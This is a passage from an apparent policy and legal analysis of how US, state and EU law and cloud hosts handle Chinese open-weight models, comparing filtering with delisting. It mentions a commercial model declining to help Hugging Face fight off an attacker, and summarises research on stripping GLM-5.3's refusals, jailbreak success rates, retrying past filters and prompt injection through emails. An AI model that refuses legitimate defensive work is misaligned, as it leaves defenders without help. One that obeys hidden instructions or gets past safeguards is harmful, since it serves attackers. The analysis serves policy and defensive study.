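These law firms were writing about the first order under the Act, which the Director of National Intelligence issued against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, in 2025. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) reports that the order covered intelligence contracts and certain classified systems, a much smaller group than civilian contracts. The DeepSeek order will probably force more companies to find out which models are inside the software they buy.

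A legal challenge to the order could be hard to win. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, the federal appeals court in Washington read the same Act broadly when it upheld the Pentagon's removal of the American developer Anthropic from its supply chain.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many government contracts, has a newer clause on language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. Agencies can use it immediately, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, although formal rulemaking has yet to follow. The clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, but not when the contractor uses a model only in its own internal systems.

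According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, contractors must carry out due diligence on their subcontractors and report material violations within 72 hours. They do not have to pass down to subcontractors the clause's requirements about origin and foreign control for "fully open" models, meaning those whose training code and data are public. DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data, so R1 falls into GSA's separate category of "open-weight" models and does not qualify for this exemption.

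Defence contractors that use Qwen have a different problem, because the Pentagon appears to have listed its developer, Alibaba, as a company that aids China's military. The Pentagon first named Alibaba in February 2026 but withdrew that list within minutes, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026). In June it published a list that DLA Piper (2026) describes as almost identical, apart from the treatment of two memory-chip makers.

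The law behind the list requires only its publication, but a separate defence act restricts what the Pentagon can buy from the companies on it. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing new contracts with listed companies. From 30 June 2027 it will also be barred from buying their goods or services through other firms, except for components. A contractor might argue that Qwen is only a component of its product, and would be wise to settle that question before the 2027 date.

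Several states have their own bans. In 2025 Virginia's governor barred contractors from using DeepSeek's AI on state-owned equipment and barred everyone from using it over state-run wireless networks. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes similar measures in other states, mostly for government devices. These measures have little effect on businesses without state contracts.

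### Bills before Congress

The No Adversarial AI Act would ban all foreign adversaries' models from federal systems, according to the House Select Committee on China, whose chairman sponsors the bill. Agencies could no longer switch from DeepSeek to Qwen. An older Senate bill, S. 765, is narrower than the DHS order. It covers DeepSeek's application and any successor from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind the company, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. It probably would not cover a copy of R1 on Azure, because neither DeepSeek nor High Flyer provides that service.

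The open-model bill that The Star reported in September 2026 is milder. It would promote American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, but would not require hosts to filter or delist anything. All three bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

### Zhipu and the Entity List

The Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025, saying that the company's AI research supported China's military modernisation. Anyone who wants to send the company goods, software or technology subject to US export rules now needs a licence, which Commerce will normally refuse. If companies comply, the listing can keep American chips from Zhipu.

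The Entity List restricts transactions in which a listed company is the buyer, recipient or user. Zhipu is on the list, and in February 2026 it published the weights of its GLM-5 model. If an American host downloads those weights from Hugging Face, runs the model on servers in the United States and rents it to an American bank, the host exports nothing to Zhipu, and Zhipu has none of these roles. Amazon can therefore offer Zhipu's models on Bedrock even though Zhipu is on the list.

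The host could still break export rules by helping the developer. If Amazon's engineers sent Zhipu unpublished code that made GLM-5 run faster on American chips, they might need a licence. The rules generally do not cover public information, so publishing the same code would usually be lawful. A host that wants to stay safe can use the public files and avoid private technical cooperation with the developer.

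DeepSeek was not on the Entity List in mid-2026. *DeepSeek Remains Unrestricted by US Government Amid Growing AI Competition* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government had decided not to add it, and describes such lists as a way to prohibit American firms from engaging with the company. Zhipu's case shows that this description overstates what the Entity List does.

Treasury sanctions of the kind Bessent threatened in July could go further. If the Treasury froze Zhipu's assets, Americans could no longer deal in property in which the company had an interest. Zhipu still owns the copyright in weights it releases under a permissive licence, so the Treasury could argue that hosting them counts as dealing in such property. The argument might fail in court, but a large cloud company would probably remove the model before a judge decided.

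### Commerce's power over foreign-adversary technology

Commerce could also act against hosts directly under a 2019 executive order. The order lets it block or set conditions on transactions in information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, if it finds an unacceptable security risk. The regulations cover AI and define a transaction to include installing or using the technology. In 2024 Commerce used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. In January 2025 it issued a rule against some Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars.

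Commerce could try to prohibit companies from renting out DeepSeek's models, or to require that the models pass security tests first. Remler proposes testing by cloud hosts only as a best practice, and the second option would make it mandatory. No such rule yet exists for open-weight models.

Hosts would have a good argument against such a restriction. The power to impose it comes from an emergency-powers statute that does not let the president restrict the import of "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Model weights look like information because they are a list of numbers that anyone can publish, but they are also working software, like Kaspersky's antivirus program. No court appears to have decided whether to treat them as information or as software.

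### The First Amendment objection

Congress could pass a law that avoids the exemption for information, but the law would still have to comply with the First Amendment. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CNBC that a general ban on Chinese open models could raise free-speech issues and would be "ultimately impossible" because the weights are freely available.

Americans who want to read, study or publish DeepSeek's weights would have a much stronger claim to constitutional protection than DeepSeek itself, whose claim would be weak because it is a foreign company operating abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. The mail in that case included the *Peking Review*, and the Court protected the American recipient's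 right to receive it, whatever rights the Chinese publisher had.

Supporters of a ban could reply that weights are more like a machine than a publication, because people don't read them for opinions. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did. The same reasoning could support a law against hosting models that help with cyberattacks.

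They would also cite the TikTok case. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred app stores and web hosts from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court accepted the government's concern about data from 170 million American users. This is a poor precedent for banning R1 on Azure, since a copy hosted there sends no data to China.

The government would need a different reason for a ban, and the one some officials keep giving could make a ban harder to defend in court. A State Department spokesperson told CNBC that Chinese models are designed to "advance Beijing's narratives" and "censor dissent". If a court concluded that Congress had banned the models for their political views, it would apply its strictest test, which few laws survive. A ban based on evidence of jailbreaks or backdoors would have a better chance, but its defenders would have to explain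 why it didn't cover equally vulnerable models from other countries.

Narrower measures are easier to defend. The government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, so procurement bans raise few free-speech problems for suppliers. Courts would probably apply a lenient test to the disclosure rule that the Treasury and the White House discussed, as long as it required companies to state only a plain fact about a model's origin. A total ban on downloading or publishing the weights would be the most vulnerable to legal challenge and the hardest to enforce.

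### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information before they release a model, and sets further requirements for developers with revenue above $500 million. A model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. R1 took roughly a thirtieth of that. If a future Chinese model crossed the threshold, the law would bind the company that trained it, and Amazon would not take on those duties by renting it out.

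New York's RAISE Act, which will take effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large developers. It adds no general duty for hosts.

AB 2013, a less famous California law, is more relevant to companies that retrain models. It requires the developer of a generative AI system offered to the public to post a summary of its training data. A company that substantially modifies a system counts as a developer, and the law lists fine-tuning as an example. The law therefore appears to require Perplexity and Microsoft to summarize the data they used to retrain R1. Microsoft posted a summary for MAI-DS-R1, probably in response to the law, that covers several of the topics the law lists, including personal information.

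### When a retrainer becomes a provider in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the company that develops a model and places it on the European market. DeepSeek is the provider of R1. A repository does not become a model's provider when a developer uploads the model to it, and the Act has no separate duties for a cloud company that only hosts someone else's model.

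A company that modifies a model can become a provider itself. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission proposed treating the company as the provider of a new model if its retraining uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. If the company does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is one third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or one third of 10^25 for one that poses "systemic risk". The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they show how the Commission intends to apply the law.

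Perplexity's R1 1776 falls far below the line. A common estimate of training compute multiplies a model's active parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

One third of that is about 1.1 × 10^24. (R1's later training would raise the figure slightly.) Perplexity retrained the model on 40,000 prompts with prepared answers. It has not published the compute it used, but a generous guess would be 5,000 tokens per example and three passes through the data, or 600 million tokens in total:

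6 × 37 billion × 600 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 operations

This is about 8,000 times below the threshold, so the guess could be badly wrong without changing the answer. Microsoft used about 460,000 examples for MAI-DS-R1, which would still put it about 700 times below the threshold on the same assumptions.

Composer 2 probably exceeds the Commission's threshold. Anysphere said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model went into Moonshot's base. Its own training would then have used about three times as much compute as the base, or nine times the threshold. If Anysphere offers Composer 2 in Europe, it is likely to be the provider of a new model with a Chinese base.

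Compute is a convenient measure but a poor proxy for risk. Someone can spend a few thousand dollars removing a model's refusals, making it much more dangerous, and stay far below the threshold for becoming a provider. A company that spends heavily on making the same model safer could cross that threshold and have to meet new documentation requirements.

A modifier that does become a provider is responsible only for its changes. It must document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the data it added. The Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some of the documentation, unless they pose systemic risk. Composer 2 would not qualify for the exemption if Anysphere kept its weights private.

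#### Models that exclude Europe

Some developers try to keep their models out of the EU. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-A13B, for example, does not apply there. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU market but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission's guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider, however little it has changed the model.

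A Munich software firm that did this with Hunyuan would have to summarise training data it had never seen, and it would have no licence to use the model. The guidelines are less clear about a host that only rents out an excluded model, but it could still face legal risk. R1's MIT licence contains no such exclusion, so Perplexity does not become a provider by this route.

#### What the Commission can enforce

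The duties for providers of new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to demand information, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can now use these powers on models released in 2026, such as DeepSeek V4. Providers of models on the market before August 2025, including the original R1, have until August 2027 to comply. The delay that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 for high-risk AI systems does not change these dates.

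The Act also regulates providers of finished AI systems. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model and offers it in the EU under its own name is the provider of the chatbot, though not of the model. It must design the chatbot so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious, but it does not have to tell them which model the chatbot runs on, such as Qwen.

### Berlin's request to Apple and Google

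Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, approached DeepSeek before she turned to its distributors. In May 2025 she asked the company to meet the legal conditions for sending German users' data to China, stop sending it, or withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek did not comply, and a fine would have been hard to collect from a company with no office in the EU.

On 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. The law requires a platform to examine such a notice promptly and decide whether to act on it, but the notice is not a removal order. A platform that leaves content up can become liable if the illegality is clear without detailed legal analysis. Apple and Google had to assess DeepSeek's data transfers, which happen after a user installs the app and are hard to judge from the app itself.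 According to Christakis, both companies declined to remove the app.

Apple and Google were easier to reach than DeepSeek, but Kamp still needed a law requiring them to act. Her complaint would be even weaker against a European host of the weights, because the transfers she considered illegal would not occur. A European company that rents the model still has to protect its customers' data and justify any transfer to the United States, as it would with an American model.

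## Where users go when a host filters or withdraws a model

Microsoft could remove every DeepSeek model from Azure without a law requiring it. A hospital that used DeepSeek V4 there to summarise patient records would then need another source, and so would a criminal who used it to write malware. The effect would depend on how easily they could find one and who would monitor their use afterwards.

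### The alternatives

A customer who loses a model can rent it from another Western host, buy access from the developer, run a downloaded copy, or switch to a different model. The table compares these options for GLM-5.3, a very large model that Zhipu released in August 2026, and for a small model with about 8 billion parameters.

| Alternative | Large model | Small model | Skill needed | Oversight lost |
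|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Western host | A fee per token; no hardware | The same, usually cheaper | Changing a few settings in the customer's software | The old host's filters and its record of the account |
| The developer's own API | A fee per token; no hardware | The same, if the developer sells it | Changing a few settings | Western filters and contracts, though the developer may filter too |
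| A downloaded copy | About 700 GB of memory; perhaps $16 an hour to rent | About 4 GB of memory; free on an ordinary laptop | Running a server for the large model; installing a program for the small one | All outside filtering and logging |
| A different model | That model's price | That model's price | New tests and rewritten instructions | Depends on the model and who runs it |

The memory figures are simple estimates. GLM-5.3 has a 700-billion-parameter base, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 700 gigabytes, which would fit on eight data-centre GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 an hour per GPU, they would cost $16 an hour, or $384 a day. A small model stored at half a byte per parameter needs only about 4 gigabytes.

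Moving to another Western host is easiest. A company that leaves Azure for Bedrock can use the same weights and still have a contract with an American provider, but it loses the filter that Microsoft turns on by default. A customer that Microsoft suspended for abuse would presumably have no record of that abuse at Amazon.

The developer's API is about as easy to use, and it can be very cheap. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, turned a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack. The test took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that Zhipu can put safeguards on its own service, so a user who goes to the developer does not escape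 all supervision. But Western police would find it much harder to get the records from Beijing than from Microsoft.

Running a downloaded copy removes the most oversight. An organisation that runs GLM-5.2, the previous version, has to handle access controls, logging, monitoring and safety testing itself, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. A hospital might do all of this well, but a criminal would have no reason to.

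The South Korean security company Genians found that Kimsuky, a state-backed North Korean hacking group, had set up three systems for running language models on its own computers, according to The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026). The group used off-the-shelf programs that work offline, so no host could see its prompts or close its account.

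Users who switch to a different model no longer have to accept a much weaker one. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), GLM-5.2 did about as well on a set of hacking tasks as the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. A user who lost access to either could move to the other without giving up much capability.

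Some users switch because a Western model has refused them. In July 2026 a commercial model would not help Hugging Face fight off an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek to break into computer systems while Western platforms refused such work. These are only two cases, but they suggest that refusals can push both defenders and attackers towards Chinese models.

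### Download shares

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year, according to the House committees' November report. The number probably comes from Hugging Face, which published *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026) in March. According to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, that report put the Chinese share at 41% and the American share at 36.5% between February 2025 and February 2026. If that is the source, the committees' figure was nine months old when they published it.

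Stanford researchers got much lower shares of downloads, 17.1% for Chinese models and 15.8% for American ones between August 2024 and August 2025, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*. The difference in periods can hardly explain the whole gap. The two countries together account for about a third of downloads in the Stanford count and more than three-quarters in Hugging Face's, so the researchers must have treated a large group of models differently, perhaps those whose origin is hard to establish. China's lead is a safer finding than either count's percentages, because the margin is similar in both. Chinese models had 8% more downloads than American ones in Stanford's count and 12% more in Hugging Face's.

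Neither count is good evidence of who uses the most capable models, because most downloads are of models far too small to attack a bank. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises a study of activity on the site up to August. No model released in 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded.

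Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A company's automated systems may download the same small model thousands of times, while Airbnb could download Qwen once and use it for months. Specialists still rely on these counts because they have nothing better. *The ATOM Report* (2026), for example, compares open models by country mainly using Hugging Face's figures for downloads and derivatives.

These figures show that the weights are already widely available outside the big hosts. There appear to be no public figures on how many customers leave when a host adds a filter or drops a model. Azure's retirement of R1 in August was not a good test, because Microsoft was selling newer DeepSeek models in the same catalogue and customers had little reason to leave.

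### A model with invented numbers

A small calculation can show what such figures would need to measure. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that users send a host 1,000 harmful requests, and that every one would succeed without a filter. The host adds a filter that stops a share *f* of the requests it sees. A share *d* of the requests moves to an unfiltered source, where they all succeed. The number that still succeed is:

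1,000 × [(1 − d)(1 − f) + d]

Suppose the filter blocks 70% of the requests it receives (*f* = 0.7). Casual users rarely go elsewhere, so their *d* might be 0.1. Of every 1,000 requests they make, 900 reach the filter, which lets 270 through, and the other 100 succeed elsewhere, for a total of 370 successful requests. Determined users might have a *d* of 0.9. Only 100 of their 1,000 requests then reach the filter, which lets 30 through, and the other 900 succeed elsewhere, for a total of 930.

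Now suppose that the host delists the model instead. A share *q* of the requests disappears because the users give up, and the rest succeed elsewhere:

1,000 × (1 − q)

The filter's formula simplifies to 1,000 × [1 − f(1 − d)], so filtering does better than delisting whenever:

f(1 − d) > q

The left-hand side is the share of all requests that the filter permanently stops. For the casual users it is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, so delisting does better only if more than 63% of their requests disappear. That seems unlikely while other hosts sell the same model and DeepSeek offers a free app.

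Delisting could not achieve much against the determined users, although it looks easier to justify for them because the left-hand side is only 7%. Those who would leave to avoid a filter would also leave if the model were delisted, so at most about 10% of the group's requests would disappear. That would leave 900 successes, compared with 930 under the filter.

#### What the simple version leaves out

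Real filters stop some kinds of requests much better than others. In PointGuard's test, Azure's filters reduced R1's malware failures by only about 3%. If *f* is 0.03, 973 of the casual users' 1,000 requests succeed, and delisting does better if it makes even 3% of the requests disappear. A host that wants to prevent malware should therefore improve its filter before debating whether to filter or delist.

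The formula also assumes that users try each request only once, but a persistent user may get past the filter and have no need to leave the host. If a filter stops 70% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a user who tries five times has an 83% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a host that monitors accounts may suspend the user after the third attempt.

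Successful requests also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose that 800 of the requests come from casual users and 200 from determined ones, and that a successful request from a determined user does 100 times as much damage. The 70% filter cuts the number of successes from 1,000 to 482, but it cuts total damage by only about 9%, because determined users cause nearly all of the damage and most of them go elsewhere when blocked. A host that reported only the number of blocked requests would greatly overstate how much its filter reduced harm.

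Both *d* and *q* depend on what other hosts do. A user who moves from Azure to another host with an equally good filter gains nothing, so if all the large hosts filtered by default, *d* would fall for everyone who needed a host. This is probably the best argument for common guidelines like those Remler proposes.

Finally, the calculation leaves out the harm to legitimate users. A filter mistakenly blocks some of their requests, while delisting takes the model away from all of them. DoorDash thought it could replace most of its Chinese models almost at once, so the loss from delisting may often be small, but it still affects many legitimate customers.

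### The cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards

The value of *d* depends partly on what users find elsewhere. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees reported that GLM-5.3 at first refused about 95% of harmful requests, and that an estimated $4,400 of work reduced the refusal rate to between 3% and 6%.

This experiment almost certainly came from Anthropic, the American developer that the committees referred to alongside NIST when they discussed GLM-5.3, rather than from the government. CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI models, published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities on 17 September 2026. Twelve days later Anthropic released its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). Vonk's summary of that analysis includes the same $4,400 figure, for about 2,200 hours of GPU time.

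Vonk gives slightly different refusal rates, with refusals of clearly harmful requests falling from over 90% to between 2% and 12%. The ranges may cover different sets of questions, but in both accounts the altered model complied with most harmful requests. It did as well as before on science questions, so the change did not noticeably damage its abilities. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do the same work for about $1,200.

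Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that open weights are dangerous. However, the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US Military Academy, reached a similar result. Its *Guardrails Under Test* examined whether AI models would help terrorists and found almost no guardrails left in open-weight models altered in this way.

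The $4,400 also overstates what most attackers would have to pay. Altered copies of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release, according to Vonk, so later attackers could use a copy that someone else had already paid to alter.

Some attackers would not need an altered copy. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and only the most successful technique required changing the weights. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit SaferAI had found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks in its test.

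A user who obtains GLM-5.3 gets what CAISI called the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, though about four months behind the best American models overall. GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on a known type of browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier, did so in 56.

Tests like these may exaggerate the practical danger. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Zhipu released the weights, and thought this weakened the case for banning open models (reported in Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The next day, a security company named GLM-5.3 among the models behind a series of bank breaches.

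### The South Korean banks

The breaches came to light on 30 September 2026. A week later, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported that attackers had exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. By 14 October, the count had risen to 16 firms and about 100,000 records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). Some records contained resident registration numbers, which South Koreans use as proof of identity.

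Shinhan Bank said the breach affected about 25,000 of its customers, while KB Kookmin Bank counted 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*. Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese tool that uses AI to look for weaknesses in a network and plan ways to exploit them. Security firms use such tools to test their clients' defences.

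On 7 October, the security firm CrowdStrike released a report identifying the AI models involved. *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (Korea Times, 2026) summarises the report, and *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) gives the details. CrowdStrike found that the attacker used ARTEX with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Some of the work ran through Claude Code, an Anthropic program that can also connect to other companies' models.

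Grok is American, which complicates the House committees' use of the case as a warning about Chinese AI. An attacker with access to three models from three developers could probably have carried on after losing any one of them. In the invented calculation, this attacker's *d* was close to 1, and it would have made little difference if Azure or AWS had dropped DeepSeek.

How the attacker reached the models might have mattered. An American host supplying V4.1-Flash might have flagged an account probing bank networks through its abuse detection, but no Western host could have done so if the attacker had bought access from DeepSeek or run a private copy. A host's logs could also help police after an attack.

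CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money, but police had not identified anyone and were still considering whether an organised group was responsible. CrowdStrike's findings about one attacker may not apply to all 16 firms. The AI's contribution is also hard to judge, because many of the targets were poorly defended. South Korean regulators had found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they had reviewed by 8 October, according to Park. Fixing those deficiencies would protect customers whichever model an attacker used, including one that no host could filter.

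### The harms that a host can reach

A host's controls work best when the person causing the harm can't choose the host. Suppose an airline runs its chatbot on a DeepSeek model hosted on Azure, and a visitor tries to make it produce racist jokes. The visitor could get such jokes from another model, but can't move the airline's chatbot to a host without a filter. If the visitor's aim is to embarrass the airline, *d* is zero and the filter has its full effect.

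The same is true of attacks on AI agents. A thief who hides instructions in an email to a company's assistant needs that assistant to obey, because it can read the company's files. An unfiltered copy of the model on the thief's own computer would be useless because it can't read them. NIST warned that security shortcomings in DeepSeek's models could put companies that build applications on them at risk. Hosts could probably do the most good here, but Azure leaves its filter for hidden instructions off by default.

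Careless deployment is a good target for pressure on hosts for similar reasons. A small firm that rents R1 with the default settings isn't trying to avoid safeguards and would probably welcome them. If the host filters by default and publishes clear test results, the firm gets a safer product without hiring a security expert.

Hosts can also reduce the number of apps and other products with security holes in their AI-written code, although the usual content filters do little to prevent them. A host could test the code each model writes before selling access to the model, publish the results and offer customers a scanner for the code they generate. Software companies don't want to ship insecure code, so they would have little reason to move to a host that didn't check.

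Casual misuse is in between. Someone who asks a hosted model for help writing a threatening message may give up after a refusal, and may not know that other versions exist. But the host has to catch the request, and the user can easily find free alternatives by searching the web.

Hosts can do very little to stop a capable attacker from using a model privately. An attacker such as a North Korean hacking group has a strong reason to keep using a model after a host such as Amazon retires it, and can change hosts, use the developer's service or download an altered copy.

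### Whether friction still helps

Defenders of pressure on hosts can fairly reply that an obstacle may be useful even if some people get past it. GLM-5.3 will not run on a laptop, so a teenager who wanted to attack a school's network would have to rent a server and get a 700-gigabyte model working on it, and many would give up. A criminal who rents GPUs also leaves payment records that investigators may be able to follow, unlike someone who runs a small model at home.

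Cost will not stop many serious criminals. A day on eight rented GPUs might cost less than $400, and stolen bank records could be worth far more. Skill is probably the greater obstacle, but AI is reducing how much of it they need. According to Smalley, President Lee Jae Myung said after the bank breaches that people could now hack with ease "even without specialized skills". Hugging Face has noticed that coding agents are becoming a direct source of traffic on its site, so a user may soon be able to ask an agent to find, download and set up a model.

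Restricting access to a model can also give defenders time. Anthropic, which kept the weights of Mythos Preview private, limited the model to trusted organisations. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything similar, according to Fasano and colleagues. That head start lasted about five months. A host that delays a Chinese open-weight model gains much less, because attackers can download it on the day of release while the host's customers, including security teams, wait.

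Hardware requirements hinder misuse of only the largest models, and small ones are improving. GLM-5.3-Flash could already turn a known Chrome flaw into a working attack. Companies that rent out bare GPU servers usually cannot see the prompts, but they know who is paying. While the most dangerous models still need a data centre, these companies may therefore be better placed than Azure's model catalogue to slow down someone with a downloaded copy.

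## Whether pressure on distributors reaches the Chinese developer

A host that filters GLM-5.3 well protects its own customers, but Zhipu can still publish its next model with equally weak safeguards. Pressure on distributors can fully replace pressure on developers only if it also changes what the developers do.

### The substitution argument

The argument for pressing distributors in place of developers has four premises:

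1. Distributors control something that affects how much harm a model does.
2. Distributors respond to pressure.
3. Their response reduces the harm.
4. The developer bears a cost as a result, and it can avoid that cost by acting more safely.

The first three premises are enough to justify asking Microsoft to filter requests for malware, though they hold only for some firms and some harms. Airbnb gave the House committees documents but kept using Qwen, and a filter protects an airline's chatbot much better than it stops someone hacking a bank. A critic who wants to press Microsoft in place of DeepSeek also needs the fourth premise.

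That premise fails if the cost never reaches the developer, or if the developer has to bear it no matter how safely it acts.

### Models that hosts get for free

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, so it earned nothing when Amazon rented the model out and would have lost nothing directly if Amazon had dropped it. It might even have gained, because some of Amazon's customers could have moved to DeepSeek's own paid API.

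Airbnb and DoorDash had also paid no Chinese developer. IANS points out that spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely American companies use the models. They are also a poor guide to how much a developer would suffer if those companies stopped using its models.

Some developers now want a share of the money others make from their models. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee concluded in November that the "monetization phase has begun". MiniMax kept its M2.7 model free for personal projects and non-commercial research but tightened the terms for commercial use. BestHub, a technology blog, links such changes to Chinese cloud companies that were selling cheap coding subscriptions based on open models. If that is right, hosts influenced a developer's licence by undercutting its prices.

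### Kimi K3's licence

Moonshot has gone further than MiniMax. It launched Kimi K3 on its own service in July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes. Holding them would require at least twelve 141-gigabyte GPUs, while GLM-5.3 could fit on eight. A determined attacker could rent that many for a day, but most companies would rather use a host.

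Moonshot AI requires some hosts to reach a separate agreement before they use K3 commercially. The rule applies to any company that sells "model as a service" and has, with its affiliates, more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. Selling a model as a service means letting outsiders use it with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. The threshold counts all revenue, not just income from K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls it "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

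Deployers get easier terms. If Airbnb ran K3 on its own servers for its guest assistant, it would owe Moonshot no money, because the assistant is a finished product with the model built in. But it would have to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently, since Airbnb earns far more than the $20 million a month that triggers this duty. It would not have to display the name if it used K3 only to help its own staff summarise support calls.

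A large company can also avoid displaying the name K3 on its product by renting the model from one of Moonshot's "certified inference partners", which presumably pay Moonshot. This exemption works against the House chairmen, who want companies to disclose which models their products contain.

A display rule may achieve little when the developer does not insist on it, as Cursor's case shows. The licence for Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, had a similar rule. Anysphere earned well above the revenue threshold but did not name the model at launch. Moonshot then congratulated Anysphere and said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership, without giving a price. Moonshot may have waived the display rule as part of that deal, or Anysphere may have overlooked it.

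### The agreements with cloud companies

In August, Moonshot was in early talks seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 on Azure, AWS and Google Cloud, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). By 21 September, Amazon had added K3 to Bedrock, and a revenue-sharing arrangement with foreign cloud companies had taken effect. Payments depend on how much customers use the model, according to 吕's *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (2026), a short report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

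TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* describes this as the first time a Chinese developer has supplied the world's three largest cloud companies on such terms, but it confirms only Amazon's listing. Two smaller hosts also have deals with Moonshot, according to Reuters reports cited by the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT. The American company DigitalOcean has a commercial agreement with Moonshot, and the Chinese company Chinasoft International shares revenue with it. Neither host has published its percentage.

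These payments give hosts some leverage over Moonshot that they never had over DeepSeek. Suppose that a host sells *S* dollars of access to a model each year and pays the developer a share *r*. The host then delists the model. A fraction *h* of the business moves to other hosts that pay the same share, and a fraction *a* moves to the developer's own API, where the developer keeps everything. The developer's loss in annual revenue is:

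S × [r(1 − h) − a]

In a hypothetical example, a host sells $100 million of access to K3 and pays Moonshot 30%, or $30 million. After the host delists the model, $60 million of that business moves to other hosts that pay Moonshot the same share, $10 million moves to Moonshot's own API, and customers spend the remaining $30 million on different models. Moonshot now receives $18 million from the other hosts and $10 million from its API customers. Its revenue falls by only $2 million, although it also has to pay for the computers that serve the new API customers.

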